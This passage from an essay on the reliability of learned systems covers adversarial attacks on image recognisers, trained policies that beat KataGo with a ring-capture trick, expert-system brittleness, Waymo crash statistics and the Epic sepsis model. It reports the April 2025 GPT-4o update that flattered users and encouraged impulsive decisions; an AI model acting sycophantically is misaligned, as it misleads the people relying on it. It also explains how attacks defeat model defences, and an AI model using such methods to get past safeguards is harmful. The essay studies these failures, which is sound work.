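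In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences. Seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient that attackers follow to find harmful changes, but the harmful changes still existed. The three researchers designed attacks that got around this, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. By 2020 it was more common for researchers to attack their own defences adaptively, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 that they examined that year. Usually, the original researchers had not tried hard enough to break their own work.

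Defences have improved since then, but with substantial drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended image recognisers from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The figures below are averages, except those in the first row.

| Models | Largest change per pixel | Right on unaltered pictures | Right under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most robust model, small photographs in ten categories | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
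| All 98 models on the same photographs | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| 30 models on ImageNet photographs | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best undefended model classifies 99.5% of the small photographs correctly. The most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. On ImageNet, defended models scored 8.5 points lower on average than undefended models of the same design. The leaderboard's models date from 2018 to 2024, and newer ones may do better.

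Scores like these are also upper limits, because they come from a standard set of attacks, and an attack designed for a particular model could only lower its score. An opponent can also change pixels by more than 8/255. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained in one of the standard ways was right on about 24% of attacked pictures from a set with 100 categories when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, but on only 4% when each could change by up to 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds that testing a model against several kinds of change exposes failures that a score for one kind misses.

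### Beating a superhuman Go program

Image recognisers might simply perform poorly, so Go is a harder test of the argument. The free program KataGo plays Go far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so it faced a strong opponent in every training game. Its opponents also can change its inputs only by placing a stone or passing.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program had access to the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its parameters. The first attack led KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attack took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another program against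 the repaired version.

The new attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move. Yet the attacking program was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

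KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. By the following May, the original attack hardly ever worked. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games by using a variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own repair after more than twice as much of this training. A new attack without a ring won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, though KataGo examined only 512 positions a move. The developers added examples of that attack to the training. A new ring attack then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

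In the second defence, the researchers alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all of the earlier attackers almost every time, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Another attacker, trained without access to the earlier rounds, took less than 5% as much computing to train as the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096 positions.

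For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack trained against it.

Human players see hardly any difference between the various rings and can learn to defend against all of them, but the programs seemed to learn each variation separately. All three defences still increased the resources needed for an attack, and enough training of this kind might increase them so much that nobody would attempt one. The two studies don't show how much training would be enough.

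### A missile shield and a public model

The SDI argument was about an enemy who would attack once, against a defence nobody could try out. Most learned systems face different conditions.

| | SDI | A learned system open to the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the defence | The enemy can observe satellites and tests, but not run the software | The attacker can use the system, and sometimes download a copy |
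| Number of attempts | One | As many as the attacker can afford |
| Cost of an attempt | A nuclear war | The price of a query or a game |
| Speed of repair | No time during the battle | Minutes to block a user, months to retrain a model |
| Length of the contest | About 30 minutes | As long as people use the system |

The first three rows are worse for learned systems. The Soviet Union could not have fought repeated practice wars, but KataGo's attacker trained by playing many games against the program it would later face. Heritage's point about an uncertain opponent is therefore much weaker here. It still has some force, since the attacker trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But keeping a system private is not enough to protect it if it shares weaknesses with public ones. One of Wang's colleagues, a strong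 player, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero without a computer's help.

Safeguards on language models have the same general weakness, and Tseng and colleagues include language models among the systems that fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

Learned systems do better in the last two rows. Parnas's enemy needed to succeed only once, whereas KataGo could lose, learn from the loss and play again. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing. In their nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. If opponents have to do the computing needed to find the attacks, the defence easily passes Nitze's test.

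That arrangement requires the defender to accept losses until the repair is ready, which is tolerable for a Go program or a spam filter. A defender who can't accept even one loss has to search for the attacks in advance, doing the attacker's work as well as their own, and nine rounds of this did not make KataGo safe. Parnas's argument therefore applies in full only where a single successful attack does unacceptable harm. Elsewhere, the premise that nobody can repair the system in time is usually false.

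### Failure rates without a fixed operational profile

An adaptive opponent also undermines the idea of a failure rate. Let F(*x*) be 1 if a program fails on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(*x*) be the probability that *x* turns up in use. The failure rate is the sum of P(*x*)F(*x*) over all inputs. A test can estimate this rate only if P is the same in the test as in real use.

When P shifts by itself, as when winter comes or a hospital buys a new scanner, the change is unrelated to the program's weaknesses. An opponent chooses inputs after looking at F. If the opponent can find and send one input that reliably causes a failure, the failure rate against that opponent is close to 1, even if the input would come up by chance only once in a billion years.

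KataGo's history illustrates this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Suppose its users had played three million games without seeing a ring failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that would have supported a claim of fewer than one such failure in a million games. The claim could have been true of games against those players, even though KataGo lost 97 games in 100 against the trained attacker.

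A fixed collection of known attacks doesn't solve the problem, because it represents only past opponents. The May 2023 version of KataGo had an excellent score against the original ring attack, but the retrained attacker later beat it almost half the time.

Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train a successful attacker. This makes more sense than a failure rate when somebody is looking for failures. But an experiment can only give an upper bound on the computation needed, because someone may later find an attack that takes less. For limited properties, such as resistance to small changes in a particular image, a proof can rule out an attack however much computation the attacker uses. The computation needed to find an attack is also a poor guide to how hard the attack is to reuse. The ring attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one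 graphics processor to develop, but a person could then learn it by studying the games.

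## Tests of generalisation and the brittleness of rule-based programs

KataGo's weaknesses stayed hidden until somebody searched for them, but the artificial intelligence of the 1980s failed much more easily. Its best-known products were expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human experts. An expert system could fail on an ordinary case if its builders hadn't thought of it. Critics called these programs brittle because they failed abruptly, without warning, just outside the cases their builders had in mind. The SDI office was considering artificial intelligence for battle management, so Parnas devoted one of his eight essays to it.

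### How an expert system worked

An ordinary payroll program follows rules too, but they are implicit in its instructions. An expert system kept its rules separate, so it could use them for more than one purpose. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) imagined a payroll system like this that could also answer questions such as how two more deductions would change someone's tax.

In a common design, each rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the patterns with the facts it has stored. When one matches, it carries out the action, which may add a fact that makes another rule match. Here are three invented rules for a medical program:

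1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, add meningitis to the suspected illnesses.
2. If the suspected illnesses include meningitis and the laboratory finds bacterium A, record A as the cause.
3. If A is the cause and the patient has no penicillin allergy, recommend penicillin.

If a patient with all the signs is allergic to penicillin, the third rule doesn't match and the program recommends nothing. The gap is obvious, and an expert can fill it with a fourth rule that gives allergic patients drug B. Now suppose that B is dangerous in pregnancy and the next allergic patient is pregnant. The fourth rule matches, because its pattern doesn't mention pregnancy, and the program recommends B without any warning.

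MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections, could fail either by rejecting an input or by giving bad advice. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reported that it answered "unrecognized response" to any bacterium it had no rules for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after MYCIN was complete. But if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not illness or death.

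Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. McCarthy thought it did reasonably well as long as the user had common sense and understood the program's limits. For example, a doctor would presumably know that a cholera patient's diarrhoea needs treatment and would look up how to treat it elsewhere.

### A new kind of block

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon agency that paid for much of American computer science, announced a five-year, $600 million Strategic Computing Plan. DARPA promised self-driving vehicles for the Army, a pilot's assistant for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy. Much of the software would be expert systems, which DARPA hoped could adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field".

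In a June 1984 assessment for CPSR, published in Cybernetic (1985), Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman objected that rules describe the world as if it were made from a fixed set of building blocks. They argued that expert systems could handle very complicated arrangements of these blocks, often better than ordinary programs could, but were badly equipped for a new kind of block. The systems also gave no indication when they encountered one, and sorted every event into an existing category, as the computer at Thule had done with the moon.

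People cope because they have common sense. Ornstein and colleagues illustrated this with a sentence: the city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. Everyone understands that "they" means the councillors, but nobody had managed to write down the knowledge that makes this obvious. *Blindness in Designing* (1988) reports a similar argument, that people cannot see much of the background they rely on, so any attempt to put it into rules will fail.

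Language models now handle sentences like the one about the council easily, though that sentence itself is a poor test because it has been in textbooks for decades. The models learned to do this from text, without anyone writing the knowledge down as rules.

### Two meanings of artificial intelligence

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". AI-1 was the use of computers to solve problems that previously needed human intelligence. AI-2 was a way of programming in which builders asked experts for their rules of thumb and encoded them. A speech recogniser based on probability theory would be AI-1 but not AI-2.

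David Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence, but he found no technique specific to the field that would solve the software problems of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He considered AI-2, or rule-based programming, dangerous, writing that "one never knows when the program will fail". Programmers developed these systems by trial and error, adding a new rule for every case the old ones missed, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict.

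Parnas complained that admirers of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers. He had read a paper, which he didn't name, reporting that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare", poorly understood and hard to change. A program that is hard to change may still give good answers, but being hard to change and giving bad answers can have the same cause. One rule's action can trigger another rule, so whoever adds a rule may have to think about all the others.

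His objection to AI-2 comes down to this:

1. Experts can't fully state the rules they follow.
2. The builders therefore add to the program by trial and error until it handles the cases they have tried.
3. Success on those cases doesn't tell anyone which other cases the program will handle.
4. So nobody knows when it will fail.

Only the first step depends on hand-written rules. Parnas's 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example of that step. Early researchers asked people how they told an 8 from a B and wrote programs from the answers. The rules consistently failed, because people could tell the characters apart but couldn't explain how. The digit reader avoids this difficulty because nobody has to explain to it how to recognise a digit.

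Parnas's objection to rule-based programs, which he called AI-2, also bears on the digit reader. By his definitions the digit reader is only AI-1, a program that solves a problem that once required human intelligence. But training is also trial and error, and the behaviour of a trained program is poorly understood and hard to predict, as an expert system's was. Held-out tests help, but they don't identify the cases the program will get wrong.

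### Parnas extends the objection

In his 2017 column, Parnas wrote that machine-learning algorithms are heuristic, meaning that they rely on rules of thumb with no theory behind them, and "may fail in unusual situations". He wanted programs to have a documented range of use and to warn users who go outside it. He accepted heuristics where a mistake could do no harm, for example in choosing among several acceptable answers or speeding up a search. A language model that looks for a proof, which a proof assistant then checks, is a good example of the second use.

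Parnas also recalled examining a doctoral thesis in 1967. The student's program answered questions about drawings, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. It worked in the student's demonstration, but Parnas repeatedly found examples that made it fail. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the program "was not designed for antagonistic users".

Some of the column's claims are now out of date, including that nobody had solved character recognition and that artificial neural networks could do only "simple tasks". Parnas made a stronger argument in a February 2019 letter to Communications of the ACM, where he warned that a trained network may fail unexpectedly on data "radically different from its training set". He added that conventional programming could reproduce anything a neural network does, which is true but doesn't help much if the only known way to write the program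 is to copy out the parameters. Ted Lewis and Peter Denning, whose article had prompted the letter, replied that AlphaGo had mastered Go in days by playing against itself, whereas programmers had spent years on IBM's chess machine.

The usual repair for a learned system also resembles the repair for an expert system. If a car's vision program misses signs behind branches, its makers collect more pictures of such signs, much as the builders of an expert system added a rule. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubted that anyone could keep it up, because every new sensor and every new set of conditions needs more data. The two repairs are not quite equivalent, since a new example can improve a program's answers to inputs that nobody collected, whereas a new rule applies only where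 its pattern matches. But it is hard to predict how far the improvement will spread. For example, training KataGo against one ring attack did not protect it from the next.

### One extra point among 100,000

Parnas warned about unfamiliar data. In August 2019, Communications of the ACM published a letter from Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, who said the problem was worse than he had described. They had tested part of Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and records each view of the scene as a cloud of more than 100,000 points.

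Checking whether a program has found every obstacle in such a cloud is laborious, so Zhou and Sun used a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They ran the detector on a recorded scene, added ten random points outside the driving area, and ran it again. Those points shouldn't make the detector miss anything inside the area, so if the second run found fewer obstacles than the first, the detector had made an error.

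Adding a few points to the point cloud made obstacles disappear from the detector's output in 27 of 1,000 scenes. A single point was enough in 24 of these, and the other three took two. With 1,000 extra points, less than 1% of the cloud, obstacles disappeared in about a third of the scenes. The original scenes came from Baidu's own training data, so the altered ones were about as close to that data as new scenes could be. Nobody had chosen the points to deceive the detector, as an attacker does with an adversarial example.

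The test has some weaknesses. An "obstacle" that disappeared may have been a false detection. The experiment also left out the part of Apollo that tracks objects over time, and the sensor delivers roughly ten point clouds a second, so a car that misses a pedestrian in one might well find them in the next. The neural network may not have been at fault, because Apollo was supposed to remove points outside the driving area before the network received the rest, and Zhou and Sun tested both stages together. Baidu's engineers, though, accepted that the failure "might happen" because the system was "deep learning trained".

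A later test suggests that the sensitivity was not limited to one version of Apollo. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) slightly changed the input to five detectors, one of them Apollo's, and found that removing as few as two points could noticeably reduce performance.

These results undermine Parnas's remedy more than his objection. A program that warns its users whenever the data look unfamiliar would have had no reason to warn them about these scenes. In a reply printed with the letter, Parnas broadened his point to cover any program whose precise behaviour its developers don't know. He wrote that developers of safety-critical products are obliged to know what their product will do in all possible circumstances. He admitted that they rarely do, even with conventional software, because their systems are so complex and badly structured. By that standard,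 brittleness is not specific to artificial intelligence.

### Puzzles that nobody programmed

The strongest evidence against the building-block argument comes from tests made of new problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to slide each blue shape until it touches a red one. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid, getting every square right. The official scores come from puzzles that the organisers don't publish.

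In May 2025 François Chollet, who devised the original test, and his colleagues reported that the best AI system scored 3.0%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 92.5%. No programmer anticipated the individual puzzles, so a program can now respond properly to situations its authors did not foresee.

Some of the 1984 argument still applies. The puzzles are new arrangements of familiar things, such as shapes, colours and symmetries, and by 2026 developers had had more than a year to train models on similar puzzles, so the general style was familiar too. In the terms of Ornstein and colleagues, the test shows that the models are very good at handling new arrangements of blocks, but it shows less about how they handle new kinds of block. An ARC puzzle is also easy to recognise as a puzzle, whereas nothing in the cholera question showed that the program's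 rules were inadequate.

### Half the time and every time

A system that scores 92.5% fails about one puzzle in 13. For someone who wants to rely on a system, the average success rate is often less useful than knowing which tasks it will fail.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agent has a ten-hour horizon and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/10, so it has a 90% chance of completing a task of about an hour and a half, and a 99% chance of completing one of about nine minutes.

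| Required success rate | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so these figures only illustrate the size of the gap.

A 50% success rate can also mean two quite different things. One agent might always succeed at half its tasks and never at the others, while another succeeds on half its attempts at every task. The first is far more useful, because a trial run shows which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a measure that separates them. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its results have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which can't exceed 0.25. Consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

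1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. An agent that succeeds on nine attempts in ten scores 0.64. The measure gives scores that are too high when there are only a few runs, because a lucky streak looks like consistency. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Long tasks probably make consistency worse, since random variation accounted for a growing share of the errors in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues.

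The paper also measures robustness to faults, which is the success rate when something goes wrong divided by the success rate under normal conditions. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks normally and 45% when some of its tools return errors, it scores 0.75. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time in both cases scores a perfect 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

The measures closest to Parnas's complaint concern an agent's stated confidence. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is whether the confidence separates successes from failures. If an agent fails 200 of 1,000 tasks and gives 80% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 200 will fail. If it instead gives 25% for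 200 tasks, of which it fails 150, and about 94% for the other 800, of which it fails 50, it is still well calibrated, and people who check the 200 doubtful tasks will catch three-quarters of the failures. The other 50 failures come with high confidence, which is the kind Parnas worried about.

### Failures that look like answers

In the evidence from the 1980s, rule-based programs that reached their limits sometimes stopped and sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, as learned systems can. MYCIN stopped at an unknown bacterium, but for cholera it recommended a real drug in a believable dose, and recognising the error took medical knowledge. Ornstein and colleagues likewise expected programs to misclassify strange events without any sign of trouble.

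A narrower difference is that a rule-based program can end up with no matching rule, and programmers can make it report this. The digit reader has no such state and picks a digit even when the image shows a letter. A language model can reply that it doesn't know, which is useful if it does so mainly when its answer would otherwise be wrong. But training has to produce this behaviour, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that it appears when it should.

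The change in how often programs fail is clearer, at least for tasks that people do without being able to explain how. The rules for telling an 8 from a B consistently failed, whereas one of the simplest learned programs reads 92% of digits correctly. Rarer failures are harder to notice. If a program fails one time in five, someone who tries it on 20 cases has about a 1% chance of seeing no failure. If it fails one time in 100, the chance is 82%, and that person may well stop checking. Parnas predicted this effect in a 2017 column, which described programs that "almost always work" as dangerous because people come to depend on them. He offered no measurements, but this calculation supports his point.

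Rare failures can be severe. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* says that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If 999 out of 1,000 failures cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average cost is about $1,010. But someone who examines 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the expensive one and concluding that a failure costs $10.

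## Service records and reliability gained through use

Parnas and Smith both thought that software becomes reliable through use and repair, and SDI's software would have had no such history. Parnas mentions a space shuttle flight that couldn't start because its computers encountered a combination of events that extensive testing had missed. NASA could postpone the launch to look for the fault, an option SDI's operators would not have had during an attack.

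Smith wrote that to learn from acting on a mistaken model of the world, you have to sense the result, judge it, revise the model, and have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". Only some learned systems meet these conditions. Driverless taxis have the best-documented service records, because American companies must report their crashes to the government and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

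### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

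It takes much longer to show that the cars are better. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for demonstrating a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance typically moves the second number up or down by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is only just convincing. The paper's criticism is that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy hardly affects a comparison of 44 deaths with 55, but it matters for a new fleet with one or two.

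Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale or into service. Waymo started carrying passengers without such a demonstration, but with a very small fleet. Its cars drove only about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable Phoenix streets have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles. Cars ten times as dangerous would have had about a 7% chance of such a crash that year, so the small fleet limited the likely harm if the cars were unsafe. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in RAND's calculation.

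### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The totals in the first and last rows below were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
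| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury, all types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

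The newest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano et al., 2025) applies the same methods to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo told Claims Journal that this analysis found 79% fewer injury crashes (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports the largest reduction at intersections. But Waymo's researchers did that work too.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has made a more independent check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars, some with a safety driver aboard, to judge which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Companies had to report even the slightest contact, whereas human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so comparing raw counts would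 have been biased against the automated cars.

That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (95% interval, 68% to 89%). The study is a preprint awaiting journal review, and its mileage figures come from Waymo because nobody else has them.

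These intervals also show that 50 million miles were too few to settle some comparisons. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Only three of the crashes involved cyclists. Waymo's rate of cyclist crashes was 19% higher than the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The later figures, over five times the distance, are much more favourable to Waymo on cyclists.

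A difference in deaths is harder to show. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but the human rate in the same places would have led to only about 1.1 fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, they would still have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. A fleet that was no safer would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer, so even two would leave some doubt. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't list them separately. The question about deaths that Kalra and Paddock started from is therefore still open ten years later, although the evidence on injuries is strong.

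### Objections to the human benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who include Oakland and the surrounding area, use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. Both choices are defensible. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, which includes minor injuries that police would never hear about. That is about 90% below the higher human rate and 47% below the lower one. The advantage seems to be real, but its size is much less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

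The average human driver is sometimes drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a car safe. The average is a reasonable benchmark for a city that wants fewer casualties, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a stricter one.

Nearly half of the 64 crashed cars were also empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with airbag deployments. The age of the cars doesn't explain much either. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

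Quartz (2026) also reports the objection that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and none of its five cities gets much snow. The cars can ask remote staff for advice in unusual situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together. These conditions limit where the measured reliability applies. A good record in Phoenix is weak evidence about Minneapolis in January and no evidence about another company's cars. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to be included in the IIHS study, but Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate its crash rate without mileage data.

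### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

The failures of a hospital program can be much harder to notice than a crash, as the Epic sepsis model showed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors want to catch early. Epic, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, sold a learned program that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their records, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

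Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With the alarm threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm for 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that did, or 67%.

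Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the program before using it. Tuning the alarm level can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't change the AUC, which is calculated across all alarm levels. In 2022 Epic revised the model's definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

Use did eventually lead to a repair, but only because outside researchers compared the program's scores with the patients' outcomes. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis without an alarm has no particular reason to file a complaint about the program. Thousands of hospital stays can pass this way, and the program seems reliable because nobody is recording the cases it misses.

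### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users noticed almost at once and posted examples. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing before release did not stop a sycophantic model update. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, and OpenAI relied on these even though some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

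One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal had weakened another that had been limiting flattery. This is a problem for the idea that software improves through use, because the company was already training the model on feedback from use, and that feedback made it worse. People often like flattery, so ratings of whether they liked an answer can reward it, and the trial with users had the same weakness.

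OpenAI's repair was easier than one by Parnas's programmers would have been, because OpenAI could restore the old parameters instead of locating a fault among billions of them. This took about a day. But the update had also spread faster than a fault on one ship, because ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week, all relied on the same few models.

### Updates, exposure and unnoticed failures

GPT-4o's earlier record could not be used to predict the problems with the April update, because the update changed the model's parameters. Waymo's record combines many versions of its software because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Its overall rate of serious crashes is about one in 90 million miles. A new version with a rate ten times worse would still have about a 58% chance of causing no serious crash in its first 5 million miles. Waymo therefore has to use other evidence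 to decide whether to release a version, and it uses the road record afterwards to check whether its way of deciding works.

A count of failures also means little without a measure of use, which changes over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that reported driverless-car incidents had risen very slightly since 2014, while incidents per mile had fallen. The paper suggests that larger fleets, not greater danger, explain the counts. That is plausible, but neither trend was statistically significant, and the paper divided incidents from many places by miles driven in California alone. Crash rates for human drivers can be unreliable too. In the IIHS study, the human crash rate in Phoenix rose by 22% from 2023 to 2024, even though the number of crashes fell slightly, because the official estimate of miles driven dropped by nearly a fifth. That drop may be due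 to an error in the data.

Failures that nobody notices are the hardest to allow for. Waymo's sensors detect even the lightest bump, and 41% of the vehicle collisions it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. But someone who asks a language model for a date usually doesn't know it, so they can't report a wrong answer. Complaint records will therefore show the fewest failures where users are least able to judge the answers.

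### When early failures leave time for repair

The 1980s objection does not apply where early failures are tolerable, visible and correctable. All three conditions must hold, and the systems above differ in which ones they fail to meet.

| System | Tolerable | Visible | Correctable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's taxis | Mostly, while the fleet was small | Yes | Yes, by updating the software |
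| Epic's sepsis model | Not for a patient whose treatment came late | Hardly, without a special study | Yes, once someone had looked |
| The GPT-4o update | For most users | Yes, because the flattery was blatant | Yes, within days |
| SDI | No | Yes, but too late | No |

Like safety, this condition depends more on how a system is used than on how it was built. A system that meets the condition at first can stop meeting it as use spreads. A fault that caused one minor crash in a fleet of ten cars could cause hundreds in one day if every car in a large fleet received it overnight. Companies can restore some of the original room for failure by releasing each update to a few cars or users first, provided the fault is common enough to appear in that group and someone is watching for it.

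## Accident investigations and safety as a property of the whole system

The Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had a service record too. The one in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and government files to work out what went wrong there and at three other hospitals. (Nancy Leveson had also run the experiment with 27 missile-defence programs.)

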